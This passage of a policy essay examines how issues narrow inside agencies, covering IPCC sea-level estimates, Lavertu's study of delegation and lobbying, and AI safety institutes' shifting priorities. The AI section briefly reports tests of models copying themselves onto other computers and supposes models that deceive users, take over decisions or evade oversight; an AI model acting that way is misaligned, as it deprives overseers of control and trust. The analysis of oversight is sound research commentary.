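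The IPCC also partly corrected the omission. Its 2021 report said that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The correction took fourteen years, but the IPCC made it itself, having considered the ice sheet in every assessment. Comparisons between countries have been much harder to restore to the summaries, because governments that object to them can still veto them.

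### Who follows an issue into an agency

Narrowing can also reflect who keeps working on an issue after the public has moved on. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, illustrates this with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. Public anger at banks helped to pass the Act, but one financial lobbyist estimated that it settled no more than a quarter of the details. Agencies had to write the rest. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the agencies' rulemaking. A consumer lobbyist expected to lose the advantage of public outrage because the agencies would work out of public view.

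Companies can afford to send lawyers to a technical consultation for years, and each detail may be worth millions to them. A citizen gains very little from any one detail and may never hear of it. Industry may therefore win back in the agency much of what it lost in the legislature, even if every official is honest.

Lavertu tested part of this argument on 247 important US laws from 1947 to 1992. On issues that usually get little public attention, 36% of a law's provisions gave decisions to the executive branch, compared with 25% on issues that usually get more. Lavertu's averages imply that the second figure would be about 29% without economic policy. Attention at the time a law passed made little difference once he took account of an issue's usual level. The study shows where legislators leave the most to agencies, and therefore where organized interests have the best opportunity, but not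 how often they use it or who won in the agencies. Lavertu describes his interest-group explanation as speculation.

### Misuse, control, jobs and rights in AI bodies

Work on AI risk has moved from public letters and summits into institutes, codes and testing agreements. Dangers are easiest to test when the result is clear. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice computer network, and a biologist can grade its instructions for growing a virus. Losing control of AI, losing jobs to it and being treated unfairly by it are harder to score. If institutions favour what they can measure, these three risks should have received a smaller share of their attention over time.

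| Concern | What continues | What ended or moved |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and security | Main subject of the British and American institutes | Little |
| Loss of control | British tests and grants; the EU's code of practice; the International AI Safety Report | Absent from the American centre's list of tasks |
| Jobs | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel; a British government unit opened in January 2026 | Never a main subject of the testing institutes |
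| Rights and bias | Other parts of the EU's AI Act; the UN panel | Dropped by the British institute and from American partnership terms |

Loss of control has done better than one might expect. The British institute's alignment fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. The institute also tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. According to its December 2025 trends report, the best models succeeded in about 60% of these tests, up from 5% in 2023. Researchers can now measure part of a speculative danger, but people may mistake that part for the whole. A model that fails every copying test might still deceive its users or gradually take over decisions that people meant to keep.

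The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, also keeps loss of control among the four dangers that developers of the most advanced models must always assess if they sign it. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to consider risks to fundamental rights only when they look for further dangers.

Work on bias and rights has shrunk the most. The British institute dropped bias from its work when it changed its name. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that new terms for the US institute's research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and included a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

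Research by companies has shifted in a similar way. Ilan Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. But "alignment" in such papers often means getting a chatbot to follow instructions, so growth in alignment research is only weak evidence of more work on loss of control.

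Measurable security work has therefore not clearly displaced work on loss of control, except perhaps at the American centre. It has coincided with a retreat from work on bias and rights, but both governments ordered that retreat and might have done so even without security tests. The institutes never did much work on jobs, so there was little to displace.

Selznick's questions about whom an organization absorbed, what it gained and which aims changed are harder to answer for AI. The British institute gets early access to models, has hired senior staff from AI companies, and received £5.6 million from OpenAI for the alignment fund. No public evidence shows that it has dropped a test to please a company, but its agreements with the companies are mostly confidential, so outsiders would have trouble finding out. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying,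 complained that developers got their own workshops with the drafters of the EU's code, while other groups competed for attention among about a thousand participants. Lavertu's example would lead one to expect this kind of advantage, but the workshops don't prove that companies caused rights to be ranked lower in the final text.

### What a narrower mandate buys

Defenders of narrow mandates say that an institute with a modest task is more likely to survive, be believed and get access to models. They have a good case on credibility, because a company can't easily dispute a working attack on its own safeguards, whereas it can dispute a judgement about fairness for years. A narrow mandate probably helps with access too, since companies want to fix security flaws anyway.

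The evidence on whether narrowing helps an institution survive is weaker. The American centre narrowed its mandate further and survived, but the British institute kept loss of control on its agenda and has more money and influence. The two governments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question, but the British case shows that an institute can study loss of control and still win support from ministers and companies.

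Narrowing is useful specialization if, within a few years, another body takes up the part left out and has enough money, staff and access to do the work. Otherwise, it is the loss of an issue. By this standard, jobs are in a fairly good position in Britain, which has a separate unit for them. Rights are in a worse position because equality and data protection regulators can investigate an AI system once people are using it but, unlike the institute, don't routinely test models before release.

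Loss of control needs a further check because the institutes that study it also study misuse. A routine security test will probably eventually find a model that evades oversight in a way no existing score covers. The institute's specialization will have served the wider issue if it reports this, designs new tests and gets officials to consider delaying the model. If it instead records a pass on the security test and files the other finding without acting on it, the wider issue will have been lost, even if the institute's budget, staff and number of completed tests have all grown.
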